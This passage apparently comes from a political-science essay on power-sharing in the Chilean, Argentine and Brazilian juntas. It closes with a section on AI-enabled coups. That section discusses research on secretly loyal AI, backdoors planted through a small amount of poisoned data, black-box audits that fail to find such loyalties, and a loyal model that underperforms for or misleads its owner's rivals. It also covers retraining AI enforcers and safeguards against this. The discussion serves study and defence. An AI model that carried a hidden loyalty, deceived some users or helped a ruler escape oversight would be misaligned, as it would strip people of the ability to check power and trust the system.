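The fullest account of what followed is the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* (1988). It says that early in the evening the government stopped the junta's members from receiving official results over the army's network, so they relied on the opposition's count. Merino was about to go to bed, but the others insisted on seeing Pinochet. Matthei told reporters on his way into the palace after midnight that the No vote had won (Los Angeles Times, 1988). He reportedly did this to limit Pinochet's options. Pinochet could no longer claim victory without contradicting a member of his own junta.

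The meeting began at about one in the morning. Fernández, now interior minister, argued that 43 percent was really a win. Pinochet had brought a document for the commanders to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused twice, telling Pinochet that he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. General Stange, who had succeeded Mendoza as head of the Carabineros in 1985, and General Gordon, who held the army's seat, also refused. Pinochet then accepted the result.

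The agency marked its report as not finally evaluated, and other versions were already circulating, so the dialogue may be inaccurate. If the document existed, however, it is strong evidence for Barros, because Pinochet still wanted his colleagues' signatures before using the army to stay in power, even after commanding it for fifteen years.

Pinochet's colleagues might have abandoned even a true strongman after he lost the vote, so a defender of the one-man view could reasonably call the episode an exception. The vote had drawn worldwide attention, and the United States had warned the army, the junta and Pinochet himself not to interfere with it. This objection applies much less to 1975 or to the negotiations over the constitution, because he had suffered no such defeat by then.

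### Why the veto held

The navy, the air force and the Carabineros each had their own chain of command and controlled their own promotions. An admiral who wanted a better post had to please Merino, and Pinochet could do little to help. When Merino refused to sign a law, his subordinates had no career reason to turn against him. Barros traces the junta's rules to this separation between the services, which existed long before the coup.

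Much of the evidence for one-man rule comes from the army. The standard account began with Genaro Arriagada's studies of how Pinochet manipulated the army's promotion and retirement rules. By the 1980s, none of Pinochet's contemporaries remained on active duty in the army. This shows that he dominated the army, but not that he dominated the junta. The personalism score can also fail to separate the two, because a leader can score highly on its security indicators even if an admiral on the junta can block his laws.

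Barros goes too far when he says that the dictatorship was not personalist. Pinochet had no equal in the army, the secret police or the daily work of government. In lawmaking, his colleagues on the junta were his equals and could block him, as in collegial rule, but they would probably have had to fight the army to remove him. Their veto also did not do much for the victims of repression. As Barros stresses, before 1981 no law restrained the junta when its members agreed, and the courts did little to protect prisoners.

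His argument also bears on the claim that one-man regimes last longer than collegial ones. Scholars have cited Chile as an example because Pinochet stayed in power for so long. If the commanders shared power throughout, Chile instead shows that a junta can last when its members have rules for settling disputes.

A commander kept his veto only as long as he stayed on the junta. Leigh commanded his own service and controlled its promotions, but the other three commanders together could remove him. Ten years later Matthei was better prepared. He and Stange had already discussed the possibility that Pinochet would try to overturn a No victory, though neither had raised it with Merino.

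### If Pinochet had controlled every service's promotions

Suppose each of the other three commanders has a 0.8 chance of accepting a bill that Pinochet wants, and they decide independently. Suppose also that any commander whose service Pinochet controls always agrees. The chance that the bill passes depends on how many of the four votes it needs:

| Other commanders Pinochet controls | All four votes needed | Three votes needed |
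|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 90% |
| 1 | 64% | 96% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

The unanimity rule made winning over one commander much less useful to Pinochet. Even with two on his side, he would have lost one bill in five. But the last independent commander might not have lasted long, because Pinochet and the other two could have forced him out, as happened to Leigh. Controlling promotions in two more services would therefore probably have been enough to gain control of the third.

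The unanimity rule could then have stayed in the statute without restraining Pinochet. Four officers would have kept signing laws, much as Egypt's military council approves the defence ministers Sisi nominates. Pinochet might also have won the argument over the constitution, leaving no independent legislature to stop him in 1988.

Matthei's career suggests that choosing a commander once was not enough to make him obedient. Pinochet chose Matthei in 1978, but Matthei then ran the service for ten years and could promote his own men. To keep Matthei dependent, Pinochet would have had to go on choosing the generals below him and be able to dismiss him at will.

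Pinochet had that power over Gordon, who refused him anyway. But Matthei had already said no by the time Pinochet asked Gordon, so seizing the capital would have meant defying at least one other service. Gordon might have answered differently if Pinochet had also controlled the air force and the Carabineros.

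## Argentina and Brazil and the rules that kept the presidency from one man

Officers in Argentina and Brazil replaced their presidents, whereas Pinochet's fellow commanders kept their votes on legislation but never got the presidency back from him. Leaving aside brief stand-ins, four generals governed Argentina in turn between 1976 and 1983, and five governed Brazil between 1964 and 1985. None became a strongman. Argentina's officers placed a junta of the three armed services above the president. Brazil's president had no permanent junta above him, but he served a fixed term and then handed power to another general.

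### A president under the junta

The Argentine commanders who negotiated the rules for a new regime between November 1975 and February 1976 wanted to avoid another General Juan Carlos Onganía. In 1966 the heads of the three services had seized power, given it to Onganía and dissolved their junta. García Holgado's *Construyendo instituciones autoritarias* describes how he then kept the armed forces out of government and filled most important posts with civilians and retired officers. The service commanders of the day overthrew him in 1970. The negotiators also feared another Alejandro Lanusse, the general who had ended the earlier regime by allowing elections in 1973.

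In the founding act of March 24, 1976, reprinted in the Junta Militar's *Documentos básicos* (1978), General Jorge Videla of the army, Admiral Emilio Massera of the navy and Brigadier Orlando Agosti of the air force made themselves the junta and took political power. The act established the junta first and provided for choosing a president only in the tenth of its eleven points. The junta's list of aims placed the national interest above "personalismo", or one-man leadership.

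The new statute made the junta the supreme organ of the state, with the power to command the armed forces, appoint the Supreme Court and rewrite the statute itself. Each service chose its own commander, who could serve at most three years. The president had to be a retired senior officer, so he could not sit on the junta, and the three commanders could remove him by a unanimous vote. Other decisions formally needed two votes of three, but in practice the commanders required unanimity, as Chile's junta did. One minister contrasted this with the earlier regime by saying "Onganía was a King, Galtieri was a Prime Minister", referring to Leopoldo Galtieri, who became president in 1981.

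### A third of the state for each service

The services also divided the government among themselves, under what officers called the 33 percent rule. Each received two ministries, and civilians ran two more. The division extended to provinces, state companies, trade unions and broadcasters. The shares were not fully equal, since the army held half the governorships and the ministries of the interior and labour.

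Each service also placed officers in ministries the others controlled. The navy held the foreign ministry, but the army ran its personnel and administration, and the air force ran trade negotiations. Officials answered first to the commander of their own service and then to the president.

New laws went through a legislative commission of nine officers, three from each service, with one vote per service. If the president rejected the commission's version of an important bill, the junta decided. Matters before the junta also passed through each commander's advisers, a joint team and the three secretaries-general. Suppose a proposal must pass three such stages, and each service approves it at each stage 90 percent of the time. If objections are independent, the proposal passes all three stages 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent, of the time. With only one service involved, it would pass 73 percent of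 the time. The difference would be smaller if a service that objected at one stage repeated the same objection at the next.

Bills that the government had called urgent, including those on unions and political parties, stayed in the commission for months or years. The economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, had to meet each commander separately at least once a month, and three liaison officers in his ministry could veto many of his decisions. In 1978 the commission made changes to his financial reform that damaged his programme. García Holgado argues that the same dispersal of power kept the regime from agreeing on a plan for what should follow military rule, whereas Chile's junta produced a constitution.

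### The fourth man

The army broke the rule on the presidency from the first day. It insisted that Videla be president and remain its commander, arguing that the fight against the guerrillas required one man to hold both posts. Massera and his admirals objected, but the air force reluctantly sided with the army, and the navy gave way. In return, the army agreed in writing that the arrangement was an exception. Officers called the separate president required by the rule "the fourth man".

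While the exception lasted, the junta could not legally remove Videla, because a unanimous vote had to include his own. By the end of 1976 the government was announcing that the guerrillas were nearly beaten, and Massera demanded that Videla give up one of his posts. Massera had a principled case, but he also wanted to be president and hoped to lead a return to elections with support from the unions and part of the Peronist movement.

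The services' senior officers met ten times between February 11 and March 1, 1977, to discuss the navy's demand. Massera threatened to pull the navy out of the government. In May the services postponed the decision until December, and in December they postponed it again. In late April 1978, the generals, admirals and air force brigadiers met in what became known as the Junta Grande. They agreed that Videla would begin a new presidential term on August 1 as a retired officer. The junta formally appointed him a few days later.

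Massera got the separation he had asked for but not the presidency. He needed the army's hardliners to beat Videla, but they opposed the elections he hoped would keep him in power. The April agreement also provided for his retirement and Agosti's. Massera left in September and lost most of his influence once he no longer commanded the navy.

The army's generals backed Videla as president but also had reason to want him out of the army, because his retirement would open the top post and the promotions below it. General Roberto Viola, his chief of staff and close ally, succeeded him as commander. The rule therefore took effect once it suited officers in Videla's own service, after the navy had failed for two years to enforce it.

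The settlement also gave several dozen senior officers a say in major decisions, which made agreement harder still. In 1979, three years after the coup, the commanders were still arguing over how to share power. The preface to the Ministerio de Defensa's *Actas de la Dictadura*, an edition of the junta's minutes, lists revisions of the statute and of the junta's procedures among the subjects they discussed around the time of a human rights mission that year.

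### Repression without supervision

Dividing power equally did not stop the killing. Army corps commanders ran secret prisons in their own zones, and the navy ran one at its mechanics' school in Buenos Aires. Argentina's truth commission later documented nearly 9,000 disappearances, and human rights groups put the total as high as 30,000. García Holgado writes that two of the corps commanders, Luciano Menéndez and Carlos Suárez Mason, acted without any control and gained political power by doing so.

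The vetoes that held up a banking bill could not prevent abductions, because nobody needed the junta's approval to abduct a prisoner. A commander also had little incentive to discipline his own men, since he needed their support against the other services and feared a revolt among them. Menéndez did rebel against Viola in 1979, but the revolt collapsed quickly.

Foreigners could not easily tell who was responsible. According to the *Argentina Declassification Project*, some American officials in 1976 and 1977 saw Videla as a moderate who needed help against hardliners, and he assured them he could make the junta publish lists of prisoners. Other officials did not trust him. A president in his position could promise concessions he could not deliver, or blame the hardliners for refusing concessions he did not want to make.

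Dividing power among the three services made the killing harder to stop and the blame harder to assign. When civilian judges tried the commanders in 1985, they held each man responsible only for the crimes of his own service. But the division did not cause the repression, which all three services had agreed on. Chile's DINA, which was centralized, also made prisoners disappear.

### Viola, Galtieri and the Falklands

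Viola became president on March 29, 1981, for a three-year term. *Argentina*, an item in the U.S. president's intelligence briefing that month, called him a strong leader who would try to put his personal stamp on policy but would need the junta's approval for important decisions. The U.S. Department of State's *Argentina* (1981), written in May, said he had only "a limited share of power" and noted his uneasy relationship with Galtieri, the new army commander.

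Viola had commanded the army, but as a retired officer he could no longer promote or dismiss anyone in it. He fell ill in November, during a deep recession. The CIA's *Monthly Report* (1982) says that the junta decided to replace its "ailing" president after weeks of speculation, beginning on December 11, and that Galtieri took office on the 22nd. Viola was indeed ill, but the commanders forced him to resign. Officers had separated the presidency from command of the army to restrain the president, and this left Viola defenceless against Galtieri, who commanded the army.

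The regime's statute allowed a unanimous junta to remove a president, although the biographical article *Leopoldo Fortunato Galtieri Castelli* places Galtieri's rise outside the regime's legal procedure. Galtieri more clearly broke the rules by keeping his army command and his seat on the junta while president, as Videla had done. In total, the president also sat on the junta for almost three of the regime's nearly eight years.

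Galtieri might have used this position to become a strongman, but Argentina first lost the Falklands War. It invaded the British-governed islands on April 2, 1982, and British forces retook them by June 14. The navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, had pressed for the invasion and reportedly made it a condition of his support for Galtieri's presidency. Weeks found that juntas start fewer wars than military strongmen, but a bargain between the services may have helped start this one.

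Galtieri's generals forced him out within days of the surrender. The army chose a retired general, Reynaldo Bignone, as president over the objections of the other two services. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Argentina--Junta Reconstruction* reports that the navy and air force withdrew their officers from national, provincial and municipal posts. Their commanders stayed on the junta, which no longer had a political role. On September 9 the three commanders agreed to restore the junta's powers. By then the armed forces were looking for a way out of government. Bignone, who commanded no troops and was backed by a defeated army, handed over power to an elected president in December 1983.

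### Brazil's general-presidents

Brazil's first military president, Humberto Castelo Branco, took office in April 1964 to complete the term of the president the army had overthrown. Congress, which the new regime had purged, extended this term to March 1967. After opposition candidates won two important governorships in October 1965, hardline officers came close to revolt. Castelo Branco gave them much of what they wanted in a decree that abolished the existing parties and ended direct presidential elections. The decree also barred him from re-election.

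That December he also limited generals to twelve years of service at that level, with no more than four of them in the highest rank. An officer who spent more than two years in a civilian post had to leave active service. Before this, some men had remained generals for over twenty years, moving in and out of politics and gaining followers in the army.

Control of promotions can turn such rules to a president's advantage. If a quarter of the top-ranking generals leave each year, then after three years a president has helped choose three-quarters of those serving, and after four years all of them. This advantage was weaker in Brazil because the president picked new generals from lists drawn up by the High Command, a body of the army's highest-ranking generals. He also had a known departure date, so an ambitious officer had to think about the next president as well.

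The generals settled the succession among themselves before Congress or an electoral college confirmed it. Commanders consulted the officers under them, and the High Command judged which candidate the army would accept. Costa e Silva, the army minister, won the succession in 1966 although President Castelo Branco preferred someone else. Costa e Silva had strong support among officers who commanded troops, and Castelo Branco was not willing to split the army over the choice.

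In August 1969 a stroke left Costa e Silva unable to govern. The constitution gave the presidency to his vice-president, Pedro Aleixo, a civilian who had opposed the regime's harshest decree. The three military ministers ignored this rule and governed as a temporary junta for two months. The services consulted their generals and admirals about a successor, though any of the three ministers might have tried to stay in power.

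General Afonso Albuquerque Lima was popular with younger officers and had support in the navy, but he was one rank below the top. Army leaders insisted that a president should hold the highest rank, since otherwise he would be giving orders to his seniors. They settled on Emílio Médici, a former head of the national intelligence service. The regime reopened Congress, which it had closed the previous December, to elect him. Although the generals had openly broken the constitution to keep a civilian out, they still followed their own convention of choosing which general would rule by rank and consultation.

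### Geisel dismisses his army minister

Consultation over the succession narrowed over time. Médici settled on Ernesto Geisel as his successor with the help of Geisel's brother, who was army minister. Geisel took office in 1974 and chose João Figueiredo, his own intelligence chief. Figueiredo lacked the highest rank, so Geisel promoted him over more senior generals. A president could by then largely pick his successor, though he still could not keep the post.

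The army minister, Sylvio Frota, wanted the presidency and had the backing of hardliners who thought Geisel was relaxing repression too quickly. He could hope to succeed Geisel against the president's wishes, as Costa e Silva had succeeded Castelo Branco. Geisel had already dismissed the army commander in São Paulo in January 1976, after two prisoners died in military custody there within three months. On October 12, 1977, a public holiday, Geisel called Frota to the palace and dismissed him too.

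Frota tried to assemble the High Command against the president, but Geisel had already contacted the main commanders. When generals landed in Brasília, officers from both sides were waiting for them at the airport, and the generals went to see the president. As in other attempts to divide an army, each general had reason to join the side he expected the others to join, and Geisel had made sure they expected the others to back him.

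Castelo Branco's limits on generals' careers may have helped Geisel, who had been president for 43 months. If the highest-ranking generals all served their full four years and left at a steady rate, Geisel had signed the promotions of about nine in ten of them. A rule meant to stop generals from building personal followings could thus strengthen a president against an ambitious minister, as long as the president himself had to leave on time.

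### Promotions, commands and retirement

In both countries, the president came into conflict with the head of the army. Argentina's army commander removed the president, while Brazil's president removed the army minister.

| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the head of the army | The army's senior officers | The president |
| Who controlled generals' promotions | Each service | The president, from the High Command's lists |
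| Whether the president kept an army command | Videla until 1978, and Galtieri | No |
| Limit on tenure | Three years for service commanders | A fixed presidential term, and twelve years as a general |
| What happened to former presidents | Most faced trial after 1983 | None faced trial |

A president who expects a safe retirement has less reason to stay past his term. In the earlier bargaining example, a successful gamble is worth 10 and a failed one is worth −20. With those payoffs, a president who tries to stay with a chance s of success can expect 30s − 20. If a quiet retirement is worth 4 to him, he should try only if s is above 0.80. If he expects prison, worth −10, he should try whenever s is above about 0.33.

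Brazil's generals could expect a quiet retirement. Geisel went on to run a petrochemical company, and Figueiredo retired to private life in 1985. An amnesty law passed in 1979, while the generals still held power, protected officers who had tortured and killed. It survived the return to civilian rule, and the victims and their families never saw a court punish those responsible.

Argentina's rules protected a former president from his fellow officers but not from a civilian court. Videla retired peacefully in 1981, and Viola came to no harm when the junta removed him. Weeks before the 1983 election, the collapsing regime decreed an amnesty for itself, which the new Congress annulled. In 1985 a civilian court sentenced Videla and Massera to life in prison and Viola to seventeen years. It acquitted Galtieri, though a military court later convicted him over his conduct of the war. President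 Carlos Menem pardoned them in 1989 and 1990, but Videla eventually went back to prison and died there in 2013.

### Whether the rules did the work

Officers in both countries broke their rules when enough of them wanted to. Argentina's army ignored the separation of posts for more than two years. Brazil's generals set aside the constitutional line of succession in 1969 and changed the length of the presidential term several times. This suggests that the rules mostly reflected what powerful officers would accept. Onganía's fall in 1970 also suggests this, because the commanders overthrew him even though no statute placed them above the president.

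Argentina's commanders took four years to remove Onganía, but a later junta removed Viola in under nine months. The statute gave the commanders a regular meeting, their own staffs and a recognized procedure, so none of them had to organize a conspiracy from scratch. In Brazil, the fixed term gave every general who hoped to be president a reason to wait, and a date on which to object if the president stayed. Médici's case comes closest to testing whether the generals would have enforced that limit, since he left in 1974 after years of rapid growth and with little open opposition. But he does not seem to have tried to stay, so his departure cannot show that they would have stopped him.

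Military professionalism alone cannot explain these outcomes. Argentina's army was the same kind of army in 1966, when it gave Onganía sweeping personal power, as in 1976, when it designed the junta. Chile's army was at least as disciplined, yet Pinochet came to dominate it.

The size of the officer corps may have mattered more in Brazil. The army had over a hundred generals and four large regional commands, so a president could not control it with only the troops near the capital. He would have struggled to know or reward everyone who could resist him. But Egypt also has a large officer corps, and Sisi has repeatedly replaced its leaders.

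Rough equality between the services helps explain why Argentina's junta had rules to keep the presidency from one man. The navy was strong and confident enough to contest the army's claims. This explanation doesn't fit Brazil, where the army outweighed the navy and air force throughout, so the generals had to restrain one another within a single service.

Fear of another strongman may help explain the rules in Argentina and Brazil, but Chile's officers had a similar warning in General Carlos Ibáñez, who had ruled as a dictator from 1927 to 1931. Argentine commanders said openly that they did not want another Onganía, and many Brazilian officers remembered Getúlio Vargas, the civilian who had ruled as a dictator with army support until generals removed him in 1945. Chile's officers, however, had no retirement date for their army commander. Their junta exempted Pinochet from retirement in 1976,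 while Videla's generals made him leave the army in 1978 as a condition of staying president.

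## What AI would change inside a small ruling group

Galtieri could push President Viola aside in 1981 because the army took its orders from Galtieri rather than Viola. Pinochet, Mengistu and Sisi also depended on people, who can switch sides or refuse an order. Several researchers now argue that advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence. If they are right, AI would also weaken the partners who took power with him, because their hold over him rests on the people they command.

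### From seizing power to sharing it

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup, meaning a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that plotters would otherwise need many people to do. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. Such systems were far beyond anything available when the paper was written in April 2025.

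The first risk factor is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the designers might never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal. In a junta, the same design could make the navy's robots follow the chairman even though an admiral nominally commanded them.

AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the head of an AI company, who could tell his AI workforce to build loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass that loyalty to the next, until the army was using systems that had it. Partners in a ruling group might then believe that they commanded their own forces, and find out that they didn't only when they tried to use them.

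The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could help one person plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else. Exclusive access also makes the other two risk factors easier to create. A secretly loyal system could work at full ability for its master while underperforming for his opponents or misleading them with bad advice.

All this mainly explains how someone takes power, but Forethought adds that even a coup leader who had human supporters at first could later replace everyone, including his closest allies, with loyal AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Davidson also signed, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly write that in the longer run, once AI runs important parts of the state, a leader may need the cooperation of fewer people to take power or strengthen his hold on it. Neither claim settles what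 happens after a coup but before the leader can do without his partners, when they can still see the danger and may have the means to act. The best available guide to that period is how officers have bargained with one another in the past.

### Five partners and one set of updates

Suppose that five partners have taken power together and one of them is chairman. Each runs an organization that matters in a crisis, such as the army, the police or the communications network, and at first people do all the work. Removing the chairman takes at least two organizations besides his own. The other four partners have agreed to act, and the staff of each will obey with a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest. The chance that at least two organizations obey is

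1 − 0.2⁴ − 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.97

This is well above the 0.80 that an officer needed in the earlier bargaining example, so the chairman has to keep his partners content.

AI systems then take over the work of one partner's organization, and the chairman controls their instructions and updates. The partner keeps his title, and the systems do what he asks on ordinary days, but they will not act against the chairman. At least two of the remaining three organizations now have to obey, and the chance that enough of them do falls to 0.90. When AI systems also replace a second partner's organization, it falls to 0.64.

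| Who does the work in the other four organizations | Chance that the partners can remove the chairman |
|---|---|
| People in all four | 0.97 |
| The chairman's AI in one | 0.90 |
| The chairman's AI in two | 0.64 |
| The chairman's AI in three or four | 0 |
| AI that each partner controls himself | 1 |
| The same, but all four use one model that may be secretly loyal to the chairman | 0.75 |
| The same, but with two independent models | 0.94 |

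With a 0.64 chance of success, most partners would wait. Even a partner with nothing left to defend would need a chance of about 0.67 to act. One who expected prison might gamble anyway, as desperate officers sometimes have, but the gamble would have no chance of success once the chairman's AI runs a third organization.

In this example, the chairman's systems only have to stay out of the conflict, not fight for him. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson makes the same point about seizing power. A plotter with the secret loyalty of 10 percent of the forces might succeed if the other 90 percent do nothing in response to a constitutional crisis.

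The result changes if each partner controls the instructions and updates of his own systems, and those systems always obey him. The four can then remove the chairman with certainty, but so can any two of them, without persuading any soldiers. Soldiers' reluctance had protected the chairman from rash colleagues, and it had also protected the public from all five rulers. Divided control might therefore produce either a stable balance or a quick series of coups, with each partner afraid that another will strike first.

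*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might insist that their adversaries keep human control of military systems, and asks whether such systems could allow for the kind of human disobedience that helped avert nuclear war. Each of the five partners could similarly bargain for the others to keep soldiers who can refuse orders.

Control may also look more divided than it is. Suppose each partner instructs his own systems, but all four organizations run the same model, and there is a 25 percent chance that someone has planted a secret loyalty to the chairman in it. All four would then fail together if the loyalty is there, so the partners' chance drops from 1 to 0.75. If two partners use one model and two use another, and each model has an independent 25 percent chance of being disloyal, both models fail only one time in sixteen.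 Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several providers for this reason. It also warns that this helps little if the providers all used the same company's AI to design their products, which in this example would bring the chance back to 0.75.

The other junta members might still let the chairman control updates to a shared AI system. Chile's armed services accepted DINA as a way to end quarrels between their intelligence branches, and a single AI system would have a similar appeal because it would be cheaper to run than several and would give consistent answers. Its updates would look like routine maintenance, so an admiral who would notice a friend losing his command might miss a change in how the system treats his own orders.

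### Whether the partners could find a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an early test of this. The researchers planted a secret loyalty in models of three sizes, then tried to find it with black-box audits, in which the auditor can question a model but cannot look inside it. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model served, but stayed low overall. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the planted examples. Partners who want to check the chairman's system should therefore demand its training data, because they would learn little from testing the finished model.

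Researchers built these loyalties for a test. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations without a trigger. Basic backdoors, which make a model misbehave when given a particular phrase, are already feasible. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some existing products play down controversies about the companies that made them. This may not be deliberate, and it is much milder than helping those companies' owners take power.

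### Recruitment and promotion

AI would make much of a new ruler's recruitment unnecessary. Amin recruited thousands of soldiers in his first year, and the authorities soon lost track of many of them. A ruler with capable AI could run more copies of it instead of recruiting people. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. Replacing soldiers with robots would take longer because the robots would have to be manufactured.

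AI would start to affect power-sharing before the coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists those who might stage one from inside an AI developer: people with privileged access to its systems, people with unauthorized access, and the AI itself. A plotter who needs few accomplices will have few partners in government. A small group has an advantage in resisting its leader, because each member is less able to rely on the others to act. But this helps only if the members have separate means of resisting, and a partner who contributed only access to an AI system may have none once the leader revokes that access.

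A ruler could install loyal subordinates faster where AI does the work, but promoting the people who remain would be riskier. Sisi took years to replace the commanders who had taken power with him. An update could change whom every AI system of one type obeys in a day, and the ruler would not have to reward any of them. However, the few people with authority over the updates would matter far more than a general does now, because each of them could influence the whole force.

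A chairman who automates his army replaces many officers with a few technicians, each of whom is much more dangerous to him than any one officer was. In Greece, Ioannidis held a position comparable to that of such a technician. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that people at the companies building an automated army, or foreign enemies, could take control of it. Hackers would be especially dangerous, since they could take over the weapons as well as disable them.

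Tampering with an AI model may require little malicious data. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were small by current standards and the backdoors were simple, but the number of documents needed hardly depended on the model's size, so a larger model would not necessarily be safer.

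### Surveillance and purges

AI would make it faster and cheaper for rulers to watch each other. In the earlier example, even a small chance that each recruit would report a plot could deter the plotter. A system that read every official's messages might find the plot before the plotter approached anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that AI will make surveillance more pervasive and accurate. It also argues that automating the security forces would weaken their ability to overthrow a ruler and their freedom to refuse his orders, both of which have long been checks on governments.

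The chairman could also do without a powerful chief of secret police, because he could question the system himself. His partners would reveal their worries whenever they asked an AI adviser about them. Forethought describes a scenario in which plotters hack the advisory system most officers use, so that it tells them all at once that a coup already has broad support. The plotters Singh describes needed a radio station or a bluff at a meeting to create the same impression.

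A leader who relies on AI surveillance takes a new risk, because he may act on a false report against a loyal partner. The partners could also use surveillance to monitor the leader. If all five partners could see a log of every instruction to the armed forces, and the chairman could not edit it, they would have a better way to monitor him than the councils that Boix and Svolik describe.

Purges would become quicker, and many would be unnecessary. In Sudduth's model, rulers limit purges because dismissed generals might strike back. A partner who commands only AI systems would lose them once the chairman revoked his access, so that risk would largely disappear. The chairman could let him keep his house and title instead of purging him, much as Egypt's council kept Naguib as a figurehead for months. Purges would also do less damage to the state. Amin destroyed much of his army's skill when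 he purged its officers, but a ruler with expert AI would not need officers for their skill.

The chairman would instead be in most danger earlier, while he was introducing the systems. Partners who understand what automation will do to them have a reason to act before it is finished, and in the example they still have a 0.90 chance of succeeding after he has taken over the first organization. He would therefore have a strong reason to describe the systems as something else.

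### An enforcer for the bargain

Juntas have broken their agreements partly because nobody stood above the officers to enforce them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests that people with different aims could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, then give those systems the means to enforce it, including military force. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* likewise describes decision-makers aligning an AGI to a constitution and then giving it the power to uphold that constitution.

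The gain could be large. In the earlier example based on Paine's model, a ruler fought because his opponents could not credibly promise to keep to an equal split once he had shared his troops. An AI enforcer that both sides trusted could hold the opponents to that promise. In a junta, it might refuse any order to arrest a member unless three members had voted for the arrest, or stop obeying a president on the day his term ended.

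Finnveden and his co-authors explain how such a system might keep to its task for a very long time. Its operators could store copies of its goals in many places and use error correction to remove accidental changes. In an unfamiliar case, they could restart an unaltered copy and ask for its judgment. They could also ask many copies with slightly different experience and take the majority's answer. If five copies each make a mistake 10 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if a flaw in training causes the mistakes, all five may make the same one, and the majority is then still wrong 10 percent of the time.

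The partners could design the deal to allow changes made in ways they had approved in advance, such as by a vote, and to resist all others. Still, *AGI and Lock-in* argues only that all this is feasible, and it assumes that someone has solved the problem of giving AI reliable goals. Its strongest conclusions concern an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily, whereas five partners in one country would have foreign rivals.

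The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed "law-following AI" in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes it, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of persons, and designers would build the agents to refuse illegal orders. The alternative is "AI henchmen", which obey their principals whether or not an order is legal. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the question of whether and why AI agents should obey the law as the start of a new field called legal alignment.

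An AI system that followed the law would protect the chairman's partners only if he could not change the law by himself. In Chile, decree laws needed the signatures of all four commanders, and the system could have checked for them. That rule rested on the commanders' separate control of their services. In Uganda, Amin could legally appoint more members to his Defence Council in writing, so the system would have had to accept his choices.

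Laws written for people may also fail to restrain AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person takes it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A rule that lets a chairman transfer staff is fairly safe when each transfer takes a month, but less so when he can reassign every guard in the capital in one morning.

Someone also has to interpret the deal. Chile's junta at first let any commander act alone in an emergency, and enforcing that rule with AI would require deciding what counts as an emergency. Forethought considers three ways to settle such questions and finds each dangerous. If the system follows what the rule's writers meant, those writers gain power from intentions that nobody else can find in the text. If it always follows a committee, the committee can stage a coup by ruling that it holds all power. Human soldiers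 would probably ignore a supreme court that tried this. If the system interprets the wording itself, it may act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought recommends testing an enormous number of unlikely cases beforehand, which would reduce the problem but could not remove it.

### Who can retrain the enforcer

Anyone who can retrain an AI enforcer can change the agreement it enforces. Instead of openly breaking a power-sharing agreement, the chairman could adjust the system to apply it in his favour. *The Law-Following AI Framework* notes that modern AI learns its behaviour through training, so designers cannot make it obey by writing a rule into its code. Even retraining done in good faith could therefore change how the system acts in a crisis.

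Developers already have policies against this kind of misuse. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much models help users who want to shift power, notes that Anthropic's rules prohibit assistance with illegitimate concentrations of power. Such rules can restrain someone who only uses the system, but the chairman in the example also decides how to train it.

The partners could require several people to approve any change. Suppose each partner holds a key and the chairman wants to retrain the system in his favour. Each of the other four independently has a 20% chance of giving in to bribes or threats.

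| Keys needed | Chance that the chairman gets enough | Whether the other four can change the system without him |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 18% | Yes, if any three agree |
| 4 of 5 | 2.7% | Yes, if all four agree |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | No |

Requiring all five keys protects the deal best, but then nobody can repair a faulty enforcer without the chairman's consent. Argentina's junta had the same problem with Videla, since it could not legally remove him while he had a vote on his own removal. Requiring four of the five keys may be a better compromise, though the chairman and one ally could still block a repair.

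Forethought proposes further safeguards for AI developers that would also suit a ruling group. Separate teams could handle different stages of training, and several people could review all the code. Each partner could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model, which would not match an altered version. But a partner who discovers a mismatch still has to act on it, and by then the altered model may already control the armed systems.

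The keys protect the system only while the building it runs in is secure. In Ethiopia, Mengistu's opponents had enough votes to limit his powers, but he controlled the armed men outside the meeting. A chairman who commands the guards at the data centre could switch off the enforcer or force the engineers to bypass the keys. The partners would have to divide control of the guards as well, which would still require them to rely on people or on another AI system that someone has to maintain.

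### Systems that go beyond their instructions

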